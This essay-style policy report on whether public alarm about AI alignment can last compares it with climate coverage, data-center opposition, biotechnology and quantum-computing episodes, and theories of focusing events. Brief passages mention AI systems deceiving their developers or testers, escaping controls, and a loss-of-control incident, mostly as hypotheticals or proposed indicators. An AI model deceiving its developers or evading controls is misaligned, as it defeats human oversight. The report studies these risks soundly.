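*Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026) lists outages at Microsoft on 11 November, the Federal Aviation Administration on the 13th, JPMorgan Chase on the 16th, and Apple, Marriott and the National Security Agency on the 17th. The aviation outage grounded flights across the United States for more than four hours, the longest such stop in 25 years. The government and most of the companies said they had no evidence of a link or a cyberattack, and Microsoft ruled out AI as the cause of its outage.

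Mathis (2026), in *Are AI-driven outages the new normal?*, reports that AI was still the chief suspect, amid panic buying and a wave of unproven theories about hackers. AI did play an indirect part in at least one failure. The director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, said the NSA's systems had failed to restart properly after staff patched them in response to the PHP alert.

These events were sudden and highly visible, but they drew attention to fragile software more than to alignment. In the PHP case, AI models did what researchers asked, and people then had to repair a lot of old code quickly. *The massive (AI?) cyber outages revealed every board's blind spot on ROI* (Goldstein, 2026) treats the outages as a lesson in reliability for company directors. The Hugging Face incident came much closer to loss of control, yet most participants in Engagious's August sessions had never heard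 of it.

The outages might still make people more receptive to warnings about control. Jake Smith, who makes videos about politics, told Grantham-Philips and colleagues that people felt helpless because they had handed much of their lives to "systems that we still, at this point, don't fully understand". The pre-election polls by AP-NORC and Gallup both ended before the PHP alert, so they cannot show whether many Americans reached the same conclusion.

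### Climate coverage over the same years

The Media and Climate Change Observatory (MeCCO) at the University of Colorado Boulder has the longest record of climate news. It has counted newspaper articles about "climate change" or "global warming" since 2004, and now monitors 131 newspapers, radio stations and television channels in 59 countries, according to its *US Television Coverage of Climate Change or Global Warming, 2000-2026* (2026).

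Climate coverage peaked in 2021. *Media Shied Away From Climate Coverage in 2025 Despite Increased Reader Interest* (2026) reports that MeCCO's count for 2025 was 14% below that of 2024 and 38% below the peak. Even so, 2025 ranked tenth for coverage among the 22 years from 2004 to 2025. Coverage fell even though, according to Legal Planet's *Is Climate Journalism Up to the Task in 2026?* (2026), 2025 was the third-warmest year on record, with fires in Los Angeles, a deadly heatwave in Europe and catastrophic floods in Southeast Asia.

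In 2026 coverage began far below the previous year's level and then recovered. Compared with the same month of 2025, newspaper coverage was:

- 42% lower in January, according to MeCCO's *We hope for the best but we prepare for the worst* (2026)
- 38% lower in March, according to MeCCO's *The fog of war emanating from the Trump administration* (2026)
- 28% lower in May, according to MeCCO's *We live in troubled times* (2026)
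- 9% lower in July, according to MeCCO's *Uncharted territory* (2026)
- 2% lower in August, according to MeCCO's *Windfall war profits* (2026)

AI coverage grew over the years in which climate coverage shrank, but that doesn't show that AI caused the decline. Any two steady trends in opposite directions will be strongly correlated. The number of electric cars on the road also grew in those years, and it is an unlikely reason for newspapers to cover climate change less.

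The timing suggests that AI was not the main cause of the decline in climate coverage. Climate coverage was already lower in 2022 than in 2021, and ChatGPT was released only in the last weeks of 2022. By 2024, climate coverage was about 28% below its peak (0.62 ÷ 0.86 = 0.72), so most of the decline came before 2025, when Simon saw AI coverage surge. AI's share of stories stayed near 10% from January to June 2026 while climate coverage was recovering, so changes in AI coverage can't explain that recovery. AI may still have contributed to the fall in 2025, or kept climate coverage from returning to its old level.

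War explains only part of the decline in climate coverage. Russia's invasion of Ukraine and the price rises that followed came in 2022, when the decline began. But the war with Iran became a major story only after January 2026, when climate coverage was already 42% lower than a year earlier. That figure overstates the decline, because the Los Angeles fires had increased coverage in January 2025. MeCCO recorded a further fall of 5% between February and March, possibly because of the war, and then rises in April and May.

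A war can create climate stories as well as displace them. In August, reporters covered oil companies' increased profits from the Iran war alongside that summer's deadly heatwaves. Climate coverage in the Middle Eastern newspapers that MeCCO tracks was double that of the previous August, though the sample has only six newspapers. Coverage rose by a third in the European Union, which had suffered record heat, drought and wildfires. These increases suggest that editors still publish climate stories when there are dramatic events to report.

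Climate coverage seems to have fallen faster in the United States than worldwide, so American politics and newsroom cuts may also be causes. Truthdig's *Climate Coverage Plunges, Though Crisis More Dire Than Ever* (2026) describes a study of 248 American online outlets by FAIR, a media watchdog. FAIR found almost 32% fewer articles containing "climate change" in 2025 than in 2024, more than twice the worldwide fall that MeCCO measured. Some of the gap may be due to method, since MeCCO also searches for "global warming". Covering Climate Now's *A Burning House, a Quiet Media, a Silenced Majority* (2026) discusses staffing as one cause of the decline, and reports that the *Washington Post* gutted its climate team during a larger round of layoffs. Cuts like these reduce climate coverage regardless of what happens in AI.

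A proper test for displacement would compare the same outlets' coverage just before and after an unexpected AI story, such as Coxon's resignation. If the number of climate articles fell that week and recovered as the AI story faded, AI probably displaced them. If the extra AI articles replaced other technology news instead, climate coverage was not displaced. Neither result would show whether readers worried less about climate change. That worry barely changed when COVID-19 drew far more attention away from the climate.

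### Data centers

Data centers, which need a great deal of electricity and water, connect AI to climate change, but news stories seldom mention both subjects explicitly. If mentions of AI and of climate change were unrelated, about 0.2% of Simon's stories would contain both (10% × 2%). The actual share was about 0.05%, a quarter of that. Many stories about data centers probably discuss electricity bills or water without using the words "climate change".

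In Gallup's *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area*, published in May 2026, seven in ten adults opposed building an AI data center near them, including 48% who were strongly opposed. Only 53% opposed a local nuclear power plant, although nuclear power was the most dreaded technology in the early rating studies. Officials have responded to this opposition. Lichtenberg reports that the governors of Texas and Pennsylvania, a Republican and a Democrat who had both welcomed the industry, moved over the summer to pause or restrict it.

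Opponents' reasons are mostly about resources and local effects rather than AI escaping control. When Gallup asked opponents to explain their position in their own words, half mentioned resource use, including 18% who named water and 18% who named energy. About one in five mentioned the local quality of life, and a similar share mentioned costs such as higher bills. Concerns about AI itself made up most of the remaining answers. Opposition was much more common among people who worried about the environment (78%) than among those who did not (52%).

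More people cite utility bills as a concern when a pollster lists them as an option. In a poll by the campaign group Climate Power, *AI Data Center Research Brief* (2026), 64% picked higher utility costs among their greatest concerns and 60% picked the loss of public land or farmland.

The best evidence on whether anger about data centers makes people more worried about AI in general comes from the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds* (2026). Opposition to local data centers rose from 49% in a February and March survey to 61% in a June and July survey. Over the same months, the share expecting AI to harm the country went from 42% to 39%, which was not a significant change, and the share who thought the government had done too little to regulate AI stayed at about 68%.

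People's use of AI also suggests that attitudes toward AI and toward data centers are largely separate. Among Americans who had not used AI in the past month, 54% expected it to harm the country, compared with 29% of the heaviest users. Yet opposition to a local data center was nearly the same in both groups, at 64% and 60%. Alarm about data centers had not spread to AI itself, at least by July. However, the survey included no question about loss of control, and it came before Coxon's warning. Anger about data centers could have made people more willing to believe that warning, even if it had not changed their views of AI before then.

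Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, extends the distraction argument to data centers, saying that people offered a choice between apocalypse and redemption are being asked to ignore data centers and AI weapons. Public opinion shows no sign of such a distraction. EconoTimes reports that 72% of respondents in Quinnipiac's late-September poll, about two weeks after the online panic, opposed a data center in their community, almost exactly the share Gallup found in March. Lennard may still be right about the press, since news coverage could have shifted while opposition held steady.

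Researchers could test whether the backlash helps or hinders attention to AI risk by comparing places with and without a proposed data center. If Coxon's warning led to more searches about AI's dangers where residents were already fighting a project, the local dispute probably made them more receptive to it. If residents there kept searching about electricity rates and zoning instead, the dispute probably drew their attention away from AI risk. Campaigners for alignment have some reason to fear the second result, because a company could answer many of the objections Gallup recorded by building its own power supply, recycling its water and choosing an old industrial site, without making its AI any easier to control.

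## Case histories: biotechnology and quantum computing

AI risk has been a major news subject for only about four years, which is too short to show how public fear of a technology changes over time. Biotechnology has a longer record. The public has become alarmed about it several times since the 1970s, usually for a few years, and the rules that followed have mostly outlasted the alarm. Quantum computing is a useful contrast because experts have warned about it since the 1990s and governments have acted, but few other people seem worried.

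### Recombinant DNA in the 1970s

By the early 1970s biologists could cut DNA from one organism and splice it into another, a technique called recombinant DNA. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, planned to join bacterial genes to those of a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters. The microbiologist Robert Pollack telephoned Berg in June 1971 to object (Fredrickson, 1991, *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*). Pollack feared that the virus's genes could end up in *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut.

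Biologists later agreed to pause some experiments, and in February 1975 about 150 of them met at Asilomar, a conference centre in California, to decide how to resume. They agreed to go ahead with safeguards, and only four or five people voted against the final statement. The next day a committee of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of the research, adopted the statement as interim rules.

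The scientists had hoped to settle the matter among themselves, but local politicians soon took it up. The Harvard Crimson's *Testing ‘God’s Law’* describes how residents of Cambridge, Massachusetts, crowded into city hall for a hearing on 23 June 1976, the day the NIH released its detailed guidelines. Harvard University wanted to renovate a laboratory for genetic research. Mayor Alfred Vellucci warned that something could crawl out of it, "such as a Frankenstein", as Time's *DOOMSDAY* reported.

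The city council imposed a three-month moratorium, later extended it by three months, and asked a group of residents to study the danger. According to Cambridge Day, the seven members included a nun who worked as a nurse and a clerk at a typewriter-ribbon company, and none had done biological research. They met twice a week for four months and heard both sides. They agreed unanimously that the research should continue under guidelines adapted from the NIH's. The council made those guidelines law in 1977.

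The alarm had not started with an accident. Bob Neer, a Cambridge resident who later helped write the city's rules for companies, told Cambridge Day that people took the scientists' voluntary pause as an admission of guilt. The same pause might have reassured a more trusting public, but Americans had other reasons for distrust. They had recently lived through Watergate and learned of the Tuskegee study, in which government doctors left Black men's syphilis untreated.

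The alarm faded as experience accumulated. The National Library of Medicine's *The Controversy over the Regulation of Recombinant DNA Research, 1975-1981* counts at least twelve bills in Congress between 1976 and 1979, none of which passed. In January 1979 the NIH relaxed its rules for *E. coli* experiments because they had caused no harm. People may have grown bored or discouraged, as Downs would expect, but they also had reason to think the danger was smaller than they had feared.

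Fredrickson, who directed the NIH during most of the dispute, warns against judging Asilomar by the lack of later disasters, since nobody there could have known that none would occur. The lack of disasters also can't show whether the rules prevented an accident or were unnecessary.

The rules remained long after the fear had faded. Eight other cities and two states also passed laws, and Cambridge still has a biosafety committee. About 130 biotechnology companies now hold permits in the city, so its rules evidently did not drive the industry away. The NIH guidelines also remain in force, although NIH's *Biosafety and Biosecurity Policy* describes a draft from August 2026 that would replace them.

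### Genetically modified food

The next large dispute concerned genetically modified (GM) crops. Nisbet and Huge (2006), in *Attention Cycles and Frames in the Plant Biotechnology Debate*, counted 767 articles on plant biotechnology in the *New York Times* and *Washington Post* from 1978 to 2004. Dividing their totals by the number of years gives these averages:

| Period | Articles | Average per year |
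|---|---|---|
| 1978–87 | 86 | 9 |
| 1988–94 | 99 | 14 |
| 1995–97 | 33 | 11 |
| 1998–99 | 139 | 70 |
| 2000–02 | 305 | 102 |
| 2003–04 | 105 | 53 |

Coverage after the peak was still almost four times the average for 1988 to 1994. This fits the last stage of Downs's cycle, though two years is a short follow-up.

Two events did much to increase American news coverage of GM crops. In May 1999 a letter in *Nature* reported that monarch caterpillars in a laboratory had died after eating pollen from GM maize. In September 2000 campaigners had taco shells tested and found StarLink, a GM maize that regulators had not approved for people to eat. Kraft recalled its taco shells nationwide within days of the first report of the finding.

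Even at its peak, plant biotechnology received little news coverage. The two newspapers ran 155 articles on it in 2000, compared with 234 on climate change, 324 on the Human Genome Project and 774 on Elián González, a Cuban boy at the centre of a custody dispute. Plant biotechnology never appeared on their front pages more than eight times in a year. Americans' concern about it stayed very low in polls, even after StarLink.

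Nisbet and Huge think StarLink received less attention partly because the disputed presidential election of November 2000 overshadowed any political scandal. This is a plausible case of one story displacing another. But rival news can't be the main reason for the low coverage, since the newspapers had published fewer than 20 articles a year through most of the 1990s, whatever else was in the news.

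The stronger explanation concerns who made the decisions and who reported them. In 1986 the Reagan administration divided responsibility for biotechnology among existing agencies and created no new regulation. The agencies considered short-term risks to health and the environment, but not ethical or social objections. Congress rarely got involved, so there was little political conflict to report. From 2000 to 2002, business reporters wrote 32% of the articles on plant biotechnology, while political and general reporters wrote 12%.

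Coverage of stem cell research rose from 76 articles in 2000 to nearly 500 in 2001, and political and general reporters wrote a quarter of them. Nisbet and Huge argue that when political reporters take up a subject, it gets more space and becomes a story of winners and losers. The causation probably runs the other way too, because editors assign political reporters to subjects that politicians are already fighting over.

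In Europe, consumer, labour and environmental groups had more say in policy from the start. Protests in France, criticism from Prince Charles and a British scientist's televised claim that GM potatoes had harmed rats drew attention to GM food around 1999. Many Europeans had learned a few years earlier that beef from cattle with BSE, or mad cow disease, could kill people. That scare gave them reason to doubt official assurances about other food, so alarm about BSE may have spread to GM food.

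Europe's restrictions on GM products lasted for years. In 1998 the European Union set up a system for labelling and tracing these products that in practice stopped American imports. The United States challenged this at the World Trade Organization in 2003, and the next spring the EU approved a few products but left thirty blocked. In Britain the public row eventually subsided, but Howarth found in *Discursive intersections* that newspapers and politicians had sustained a conflict over the risks despite short news cycles, so quick turnover in the news does not always end a dispute.

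In the United States, farmers kept planting GM crops, and 68% of soy was GM in 2000. Bills to require labels failed year after year, and Congress did not pass a national labelling law until 2016. Investors reacted faster than regulators, and by December 1999 shares in the biotechnology company Monsanto had fallen by more than a third from their peak. Monsanto merged with a drug company.

The same public can accept one use of a technology and reject another. Marks et al. (2007), in *Mass media framing of biotechnology*, conclude that news coverage could have made people more negative about farm biotechnology and more positive about medical uses. Patients can see the benefit of a new drug, but shoppers got little noticeable benefit from maize that was cheaper to grow. Reactions also depend on wording. The National Academies report that "agricultural biotechnology" evokes neutral images of scientists,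 while "genetic modification" evokes words such as "mutant" and "monster". Pollsters who use different terms may therefore find different levels of fear.

### The gene-edited babies of 2018

In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited when they were embryos, to try to make them resistant to HIV. People now had particular children to think about, although nobody had shown that the editing had harmed them. Scientists and ethicists around the world condemned the experiment because the girls could not consent, doctors had safer ways to protect them from HIV, and the girls might pass the changes on to their own children.

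A Chinese court sentenced He to three years in prison in December 2019, in the same week as the first reports of the disease later named COVID-19. The sentence concluded the case and the pandemic then dominated the news, so their effects on public attention are hard to separate. The scandal changed the law more in China than elsewhere. In 2021 China closed a gap in its law by making it a crime to implant edited human embryos. Many other countries already had bans, and Congress had blocked such trials in the United States since 2015 through a clause in its annual spending laws.

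### Mirror life and AI-designed pathogens

Many molecules in living things could exist in two mirror-image forms, like a left and a right hand, but life uses almost only one form of each. A mirror bacterium would be built entirely from the opposite forms. *Alerte à la biologie miroir*, in CNRS Le journal, describes how a group of 38 scientists argued in 2024 that such organisms could endanger life on Earth.

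Immune systems, antibiotics and the viruses that prey on bacteria all work by fitting molecules of the usual shape, so they might fail against a mirror bacterium, which could then spread through people, crops and wildlife. *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* (Ireland, 2026) reports that no group is known to be trying to make one and that experts think it would take 10 to 30 years. But laboratories have already made mirror enzymes that copy mirror genetic material, partly because mirror molecules may make longer-lasting drugs. The National Academies' *Mirror Image Biology* (2026) therefore treats mirror molecules separately from self-sufficient mirror cells, which do not yet exist.

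Kalra, Crawford and colleagues (2026), in *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*, think that there are few reliable early warning signs of mirror life and that it might already be too late to contain it once the first experiment succeeds. If so, people who want action can't wait for a focusing event to draw the public's attention. A minor food recall gave GM campaigners a chance to make their case, but any accident with mirror life might be a disaster.

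The response has so far been mostly voluntary. ECOticias reports that UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a global moratorium on creating mirror cells, and that the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation and Renaissance Philanthropy have refused to fund such work. Carnegie Endowment (2025) proposes a code of conduct and promises by scientists and funders as steps towards government action. These voluntary measures resemble the pause before Asilomar, but agreement among scientists would be harder to enforce today. The virologist Michael Imperiale told Michigan Public (2025) that very few people could do such research in the 1970s, but the tools are now cheap and widespread.

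Fear of AI-designed pathogens has grown over the same years. AI could help someone make a dangerous virus in two main ways. A chatbot can explain laboratory methods and help fix mistakes, which might let less skilled people attempt the work. Specialised models trained on genetic sequences can propose new ones. In 2025 researchers at Stanford University and the Arc Institute used such models to design working viruses that infect bacteria. An attacker would still have to obtain the DNA, assemble the virus and grow it.

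Companies that sell made-to-order DNA can compare orders with known dangerous sequences, but a newly designed sequence may resemble none of them. Another safeguard is to limit what AI models will help with. California's 2025 law on the most powerful models requires large developers to publish how they handle catastrophic risks, including expert-level help with biological weapons. Neither mirror life nor AI-assisted pathogen design has yet gone through a full cycle of public alarm, so neither shows how such a fear would end.

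### How a quantum computer would break encryption

Much of the encryption on the internet relies on arithmetic that is easy to do but hard to reverse. In RSA, a common system, a computer multiplies two large prime numbers and publishes the product. Anyone can use the product to encrypt a message, but decrypting it requires the two primes, and an ordinary computer would need an impractically long time to work them out from the product.

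In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor found a way for a quantum computer to do it. The method turns the search for the primes into a search for a repeating pattern. A small example, with 15 as the published number, shows how:

1. Choose a number that shares no factor with 15, such as 7.
2. Divide successive powers of 7 by 15 and keep the remainders, which are 7, 4, 13, 1, and then 7, 4, 13, 1 again. The pattern repeats every four steps.
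3. Halve the four to get two, and calculate 7² = 49.
4. Take the numbers on either side of 49, which are 48 and 50. The largest factor that 48 shares with 15 is 3, and the largest that 50 shares with 15 is 5. These are the two primes.

Real keys often use numbers with 617 digits, and their patterns are far too long for an ordinary computer to find. A quantum computer can represent a vast number of powers at once, but reading the machine gives only one result. Shor's method makes the possibilities interfere like waves, so that results revealing the pattern's length reinforce one another and most others cancel out. A related calculation would break elliptic-curve encryption, the other widely used kind. No known quantum computer is large and reliable enough to break real keys of either kind.

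The danger begins before such a machine exists, because spies can copy encrypted data now and store it until they can read it. Suppose a hospital sends an encrypted patient record in 2027 that should stay private for 30 years. If someone copies it then and builds a suitable quantum computer in 2040, they can read it 17 years too early. Changing the hospital's encryption in 2035 would protect later messages but not the stolen copy.

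### New encryption without public alarm

The solution, called post-quantum cryptography, is to use mathematical problems that neither kind of computer is known to solve quickly. In 2016 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) invited experts worldwide to propose such systems and try to break each other's. In 2022 researchers broke one promising candidate, SIKE, in about an hour on an ordinary computer. NIST published its first three finished standards in August 2024.

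Governments then began to set deadlines. On 22 June 2026 President Trump signed two orders, which *Trump signs 2 orders to prepare the US for a quantum future* (Kelley, 2026) describes as an effort to protect current infrastructure and speed up American quantum research. *Federální orgány Spojených států musejí přejít na postkvantové šifrování do roku 2030* (Krčmář) reports that federal bodies must switch to post-quantum encryption by 2030, while *NIST Publishes Guidance to Meet Federal Post-Quantum Deadlines* (Coker, 2026) gives the deadline as 2031. The dates may refer to different parts of the work, since the administration set several deadlines.

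Three days after the orders, the White House budget office told agencies to change their systems in phases and submit plans (Kelley, 2026, *OMB issues instructions for agency migration to quantum-proof encryption*). In October NIST published a roadmap for putting the standards into use. Dille (2026, *NIST issues roadmap for transition to post-quantum encryption standards*) says it should help organisations make their own plans. Coker notes that the guidance shows agencies how to put their most sensitive systems first.

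These are still plans, and some agencies will probably miss the dates. In September, Gault (2026) was still arguing in *The quantum security deadline just got harder to ignore* that quantum security is a present defence priority and not "a future planning exercise". This suggests that some officials are treating the danger as distant.

Most of the public knows little about the technology. Three surveys asked about it in different ways:

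- In France and Germany, 78% of adults were aware of quantum science and technology, but 49% had heard of it without knowing what it was, according to Davies (2025), in *Most Europeans know about quantum without knowing specifically what it is*.
- In the United Kingdom, QCS Hub's *Public Dialogue on Quantum Computing* found that 60% had heard of quantum computers and 11% claimed more than a little knowledge.
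- In October 2024, MIT Sloan reports, half of 1,375 US residents had some knowledge of quantum computing and a quarter were not familiar with it at all.

Americans are not necessarily better informed than Britons, because "some" knowledge is much less than "more than a little". These figures also don't measure fear. The closest result to a measure of fear is that almost half of the French and German respondents were optimistic about quantum technology's effects on areas including cybersecurity. Quantum Flagship's *New survey reveals public support for quantum science and technology* (2025) presents the same survey as good news for a European research programme worth more than €1 billion. That programme had little reason to ask whether people worried about the security of their bank accounts. Many respondents may also have been optimistic because nobody had told them about the threat to encryption.

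### Why some technologies cause alarm

The cases differ in whether the public could see victims, whether people had moral objections, whether experts had a technical fix, and whether one agency had clear responsibility.

| Case | Visible victims | Moral objection | Technical fix | Responsible agency | Public alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA | None | Yes, to altering life | Secure laboratories | NIH | Strong for a few years |
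| GM food | No proven ones | Yes, more prominent in Europe | Partial: separating crops | Three in the United States | Strong in Europe, weak in the United States |
| Gene-edited babies | Known children, no proven harm | Very strong | None once a child is born | National health authorities | Intense and short |
| Mirror life | None | Some | None known after release | None | Little so far |
| AI-designed pathogens | None known | Mainly to misuse | Partial: screening and model limits | None | Usually part of alarm about AI |
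| Quantum computing | None known | Little | New encryption | NIST sets the standards | Very little |

Visible victims do not explain the differences well. Cambridge residents packed city hall over a hypothetical germ, while American shoppers stayed calm after StarLink got into their food. A technical fix and a responsible agency don't guarantee calm either. Recombinant DNA had both by June 1976, when the Cambridge dispute was just beginning. However, the NIH was a less reassuring agency than NIST. The biochemist Erwin Chargaff objected that the NIH would be regulating research it also paid for, according to the National Library of Medicine.

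Moral objections distinguish biotechnology from quantum computing more clearly. People accused genetic engineers of tampering with nature, but hardly anyone feels that way about a new method of factoring numbers. People also see no sign that their data has been stolen, whereas shoppers see GM labels every week.

Quantum computing may have been easier to manage mainly because fixing the threat to encryption harms few powerful interests. Organisations can replace their encryption while companies go on building better quantum computers. The June orders combined security with support for the industry, including investment in sensing, networks, workers and domestic supply chains (Jamison, 2026, *Trump Signs EOs Advancing Quantum Technology, Post-Quantum Cybersecurity*). Intelligence agencies also want to protect their own secrets, so they had a reason to act without pressure from voters. Opponents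 of GM food, by contrast, wanted rules that would cost farmers and seed companies money.

Comparing two technologies can't show which of these differences matters, because biotechnology and quantum computing differ in nearly all these ways at once. The warnings about them also came in different decades and political climates. Counting each biotechnology episode separately helps only a little, because later episodes carried over rules and arguments from earlier ones.

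The choice of cases also creates a bias. Asilomar is famous, and people often look to it for lessons about AI. The researcher Katja Grace, for example, wrote a detailed case study of it that an AI safety institute hosts. Quantum computing also gets attention as a danger that officials addressed early. A danger that both the public and officials overlooked would leave no meeting, ordinance or deadline to study. Anyone who compares only famous successes will therefore overestimate how often quiet expert work is enough.

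The public might still become alarmed about quantum computing very quickly if someone used it to read millions of private messages. The year 2000 computer bug, known as Y2K, shows that a technical fault can hold public attention. The two newspapers in Nisbet and Huge's study ran 196 articles on it in 2000, more than on GM crops, even though most of the feared failures had not occurred. Unlike Y2K, however, the quantum threat has no known date, because nobody knows when a quantum computer will break a real encryption key.

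### Competing with AI or joined to it

Specialists increasingly discuss biotechnology and AI together. In February 2025 about 300 people met at Asilomar for the fiftieth anniversary of the original conference. Their themes included biological weapons, mirror life, and AI and biotechnology, according to Los Angeles Review of Books' *If Anything Can Happen, It Certainly Will*. MIT Media Lab's *Kevin Esvelt and the Spirit of Asilomar* says the biologist Kevin Esvelt's contribution to the meeting concerned the overlap between the two technologies. Rice Magazine's *A Scientific Reckoning Returns* reports that gene editing and AI have each led people to ask whether another "Asilomar moment" has arrived.

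Meetings of experts are weak evidence about the public, and no poll seems to have measured whether people who worry about engineered viruses worry more or less about AI. Linking AI to biotechnology could plausibly help campaigners on AI risk. A man-made epidemic is easier to picture than a system escaping control, and in Trippenbach and colleagues' survey, messages about weapons of mass destruction did better than messages about extinction. Biotechnology is therefore more likely to draw attention to AI than away from it, at least among the public. Experts and funders are less able to attend to both, since a biologist who works on mirror life all year can't also work on screening AI-designed DNA.

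But people can worry about AI-designed viruses without paying attention to alignment. The usual fear is that a person will misuse an AI system, and a model that refuses to help terrorists could still deceive its developers. A law requiring DNA companies to screen every order could satisfy most worried voters without making more capable AI systems any easier to control.

Quantum computing gets so little public attention that it can't be taking much from AI. The two are more likely to compete for attention inside government offices. The security staff who must replace their agencies' encryption by the early 2030s are often the same people who have to install urgent patches when AI finds flaws in old software, as it did with PHP in October 2026.

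## What keeps a problem on the agenda, and what this means for alignment

Cambridge, Massachusetts, still has a biosafety committee that grew out of fears about genetic research half a century ago. People who want lasting work on AI alignment may likewise not need to keep the public worried for years, if a short period of attention can produce rules and offices that outlast it. Political scientists have measured how often this happens and studied which events lead to it.

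### What remains after attention peaks

Downs thought the public would lose interest in most problems, but he observed that the agencies and programmes governments create at the height of interest usually survive. One example was the Office of Economic Opportunity, which the US government set up in 1964 for its War on Poverty. By 1972 poverty had faded as an issue, but the office was still running. Congress replaced it in 1975 and abolished its successor in 1981, though some of the office's programmes, such as Head Start for young children, continue today.

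Peters and Hogwood tested the idea on 2,071 changes to US federal organisations between March 1933 and July 1982. They counted new organisations, organisations replaced by others that did similar work, and organisations abolished without replacement. In almost every policy area, this activity clearly peaked in one decade. In areas that peaked in the 1940s or 1960s, activity was on average 66% higher after the peak than before it.

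That figure is shaky because it covers five areas, and one of them, education, peaked in the 1970s by Peters and Hogwood's count, so it has no later decade to compare. Defence had 13 changes in 1933–39, 250 in the 1940s and 81 in the 1950s. The Cold War explains the 1950s number at least as well as any lasting effect of wartime attention.

Peters and Hogwood also compared the changes with answers to the most-important-problem question in 79 Gallup polls. Public concern and agency activity peaked in the same decade in seven of 12 areas. Agency activity peaked a decade later in four others, including the environment, and peaked first only in social welfare. Governments therefore seem to act during or after a peak in public concern more often than before it. But figures grouped by decade can't show whether the delay was one year or nearly twenty, which matters for AI because it has changed so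 much in the four years since ChatGPT.

### Which events change policy

The political scientist John Kingdon coined the term "focusing event" in 1984 as part of a wider theory, summarised in *During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021). Kingdon described three streams: problems that compete for officials' attention, policies that specialists have ready, and politics, meaning who governs and how they read the national mood. Advocates have a chance to change policy when the three come together, and a disaster can supply the problem.

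Thomas Birkland later defined the term more strictly. A potential focusing event is sudden and fairly rare. It does harm, or reveals a possible harm, to a particular place or group, and the public and policymakers learn of it at almost the same time. He calls such events "potential" because nobody can tell beforehand which ones will matter.

Birkland's *After Disaster* compares earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. The *Exxon Valdez* oil spill of 1989 ended a long deadlock in Congress and led to the Oil Pollution Act of 1990. School shootings in the United States get at least as much attention but seldom lead to new law. DeLeo and colleagues explain that on such bitterly disputed issues, each side repeatedly promotes its own account of the problem to keep the other side's off the agenda.

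Earthquakes and hurricanes also lead to different policies. According to a summary of Birkland's work on MIT OpenCourseWare, debate after earthquakes is mainly about preventing damage, while debate after hurricanes is mainly about relief. Birkland attributes this to the broad and cohesive coalition of people who work on earthquakes, which suggests that when an event gets officials' attention, what they hear depends on who had already organised.

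One dramatic AI accident may not be enough to bring about new policy. DeLeo and colleagues report that single events rarely lead to policy change, which usually comes only after experience has accumulated. Many laws that do follow a disaster only increase funding for existing programmes, without much study of whether those programmes work.

Good proposals can go a long time without attention. *US Environmental Policy and Politics from the 1960s to the 1990s* describes how specialists in the 1970s recommended economic incentives as an alternative to environmental regulation. The idea did not suit the politics of the decade, and it got serious consideration only in the 1990s.

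### Budgets, duties, reports and groups

Peters and Hogwood argue that once an agency exists, its supporters no longer have to prove that the problem is the government's business. Its staff want to keep their jobs. The people it serves want to keep their benefits, and often have a legal right to be consulted before anything changes.

A budget helps keep a problem on the agenda because officials usually base next year's figure on this year's, so removing it takes effort. A legal duty requires officials or companies to act even when nobody is paying attention, and a court can enforce it. Regular reports give journalists and legislators a reason to return to the subject. Organised groups notice when the budget, the legal duty or the reports stop working.

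Suppose Congress creates an AI testing office in 2027. The office must test every very powerful model before release and report each quarter how often models deceived their testers. By 2030, the public is paying attention to other issues. If the reported rate then rises from 1% to 4%, reporters have a story and legislators have grounds for a hearing, even though no accident has happened.

But suppose that by then Congress has also halved the office's staff while the number of models has doubled. Each model now gets a quarter of the attention it got in 2027 (½ ÷ 2), even though the law hasn't changed. Something like this happened to American disaster planning. Scholars Strategy Network's *Thomas A. Birkland* gives Birkland's view that the shift in focus after the attacks of September 2001 helped erode the government's capacity to manage disasters, as Hurricane Katrina revealed in 2005. One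 danger had displaced another within the government, regardless of what the public was worried about.

### How alignment compares

Alignment lacks several things that helped earlier causes. It is technical, so a legislator can't easily judge whether a company has fixed a problem or only hidden it. It also has few visible victims. An oil spill leaves fishermen who can sue, testify and demand a seat on a committee, but the people an uncontrolled AI system might harm in 2035 have no group to represent them. Success would also be hard to see, as it was after Asilomar.

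There may also be no warning accident. Suppose, for illustration, that each year brings a 20% chance of a serious but containable accident and a 5% chance of an irreversible one, and that the two never happen in the same year. The containable accident then comes first in 20 ÷ (20 + 5), or 80%, of cases. In the other 20%, the irreversible accident happens before any event big enough to move Congress to prevent it.

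The Hugging Face incident of July 2026 was sudden and revealed a possible future harm, but it did not fully meet Birkland's definition of a focusing event, which requires policymakers and the public to learn of the event at nearly the same time. Specialists and some officials learned of it quickly, while most people in Engagious's August focus groups had never heard of it. A containable accident can therefore happen without serving as a public warning.

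Alignment does have some advantages. Only a few companies build the most powerful systems, so a law covering just those firms could have a large effect, whereas a climate law has to cover millions of cars and boilers. Many of the people who understand the danger best work at those firms and have asked for government help. Neither party is closely identified with the issue yet, and most Americans want the government to keep AI under human control.

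Alignment could also reach the agenda without a major accident if it had good indicators, which are statistics that track a problem over time. DeLeo and colleagues note that emerging diseases usually reach the agenda this way, as case counts accumulate. COVID-19 did not meet the strict definition of a focusing event, because it was neither sudden nor unexpected by experts. Counts of incidents in which AI systems escaped controls or deceived their developers could serve as indicators for alignment, provided that companies had to report them.

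### Four ways to sustain attention

Trippenbach and colleagues want campaigners to lead with jobs and children, the subjects that did best in their message test. They argue that when the public pays little attention to an issue, elites and lobbyists settle it, so campaigners need the attention that people already give to work and family. They compare AI with the environment, where separate worries about air, wildlife and energy eventually merged into one lasting agenda. AI Now Institute's *A Roadmap for Action* has a different aim, to limit the industry's power, but it also recommends choosing issues rooted in people's lives, and it links AI to economic populism.

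Social media is the discouraging precedent. Newsroom America's *Democrats Win AI Mandate in Midterms* (2026) reports the technology writer Casey Newton's observation that Congress never passed meaningful regulation in response to the social media debate that began after 2016. Judges and juries have done most of the regulating instead. Parents' alarm was evidently not enough by itself, even though social media was closer to most families' lives than AI alignment is.

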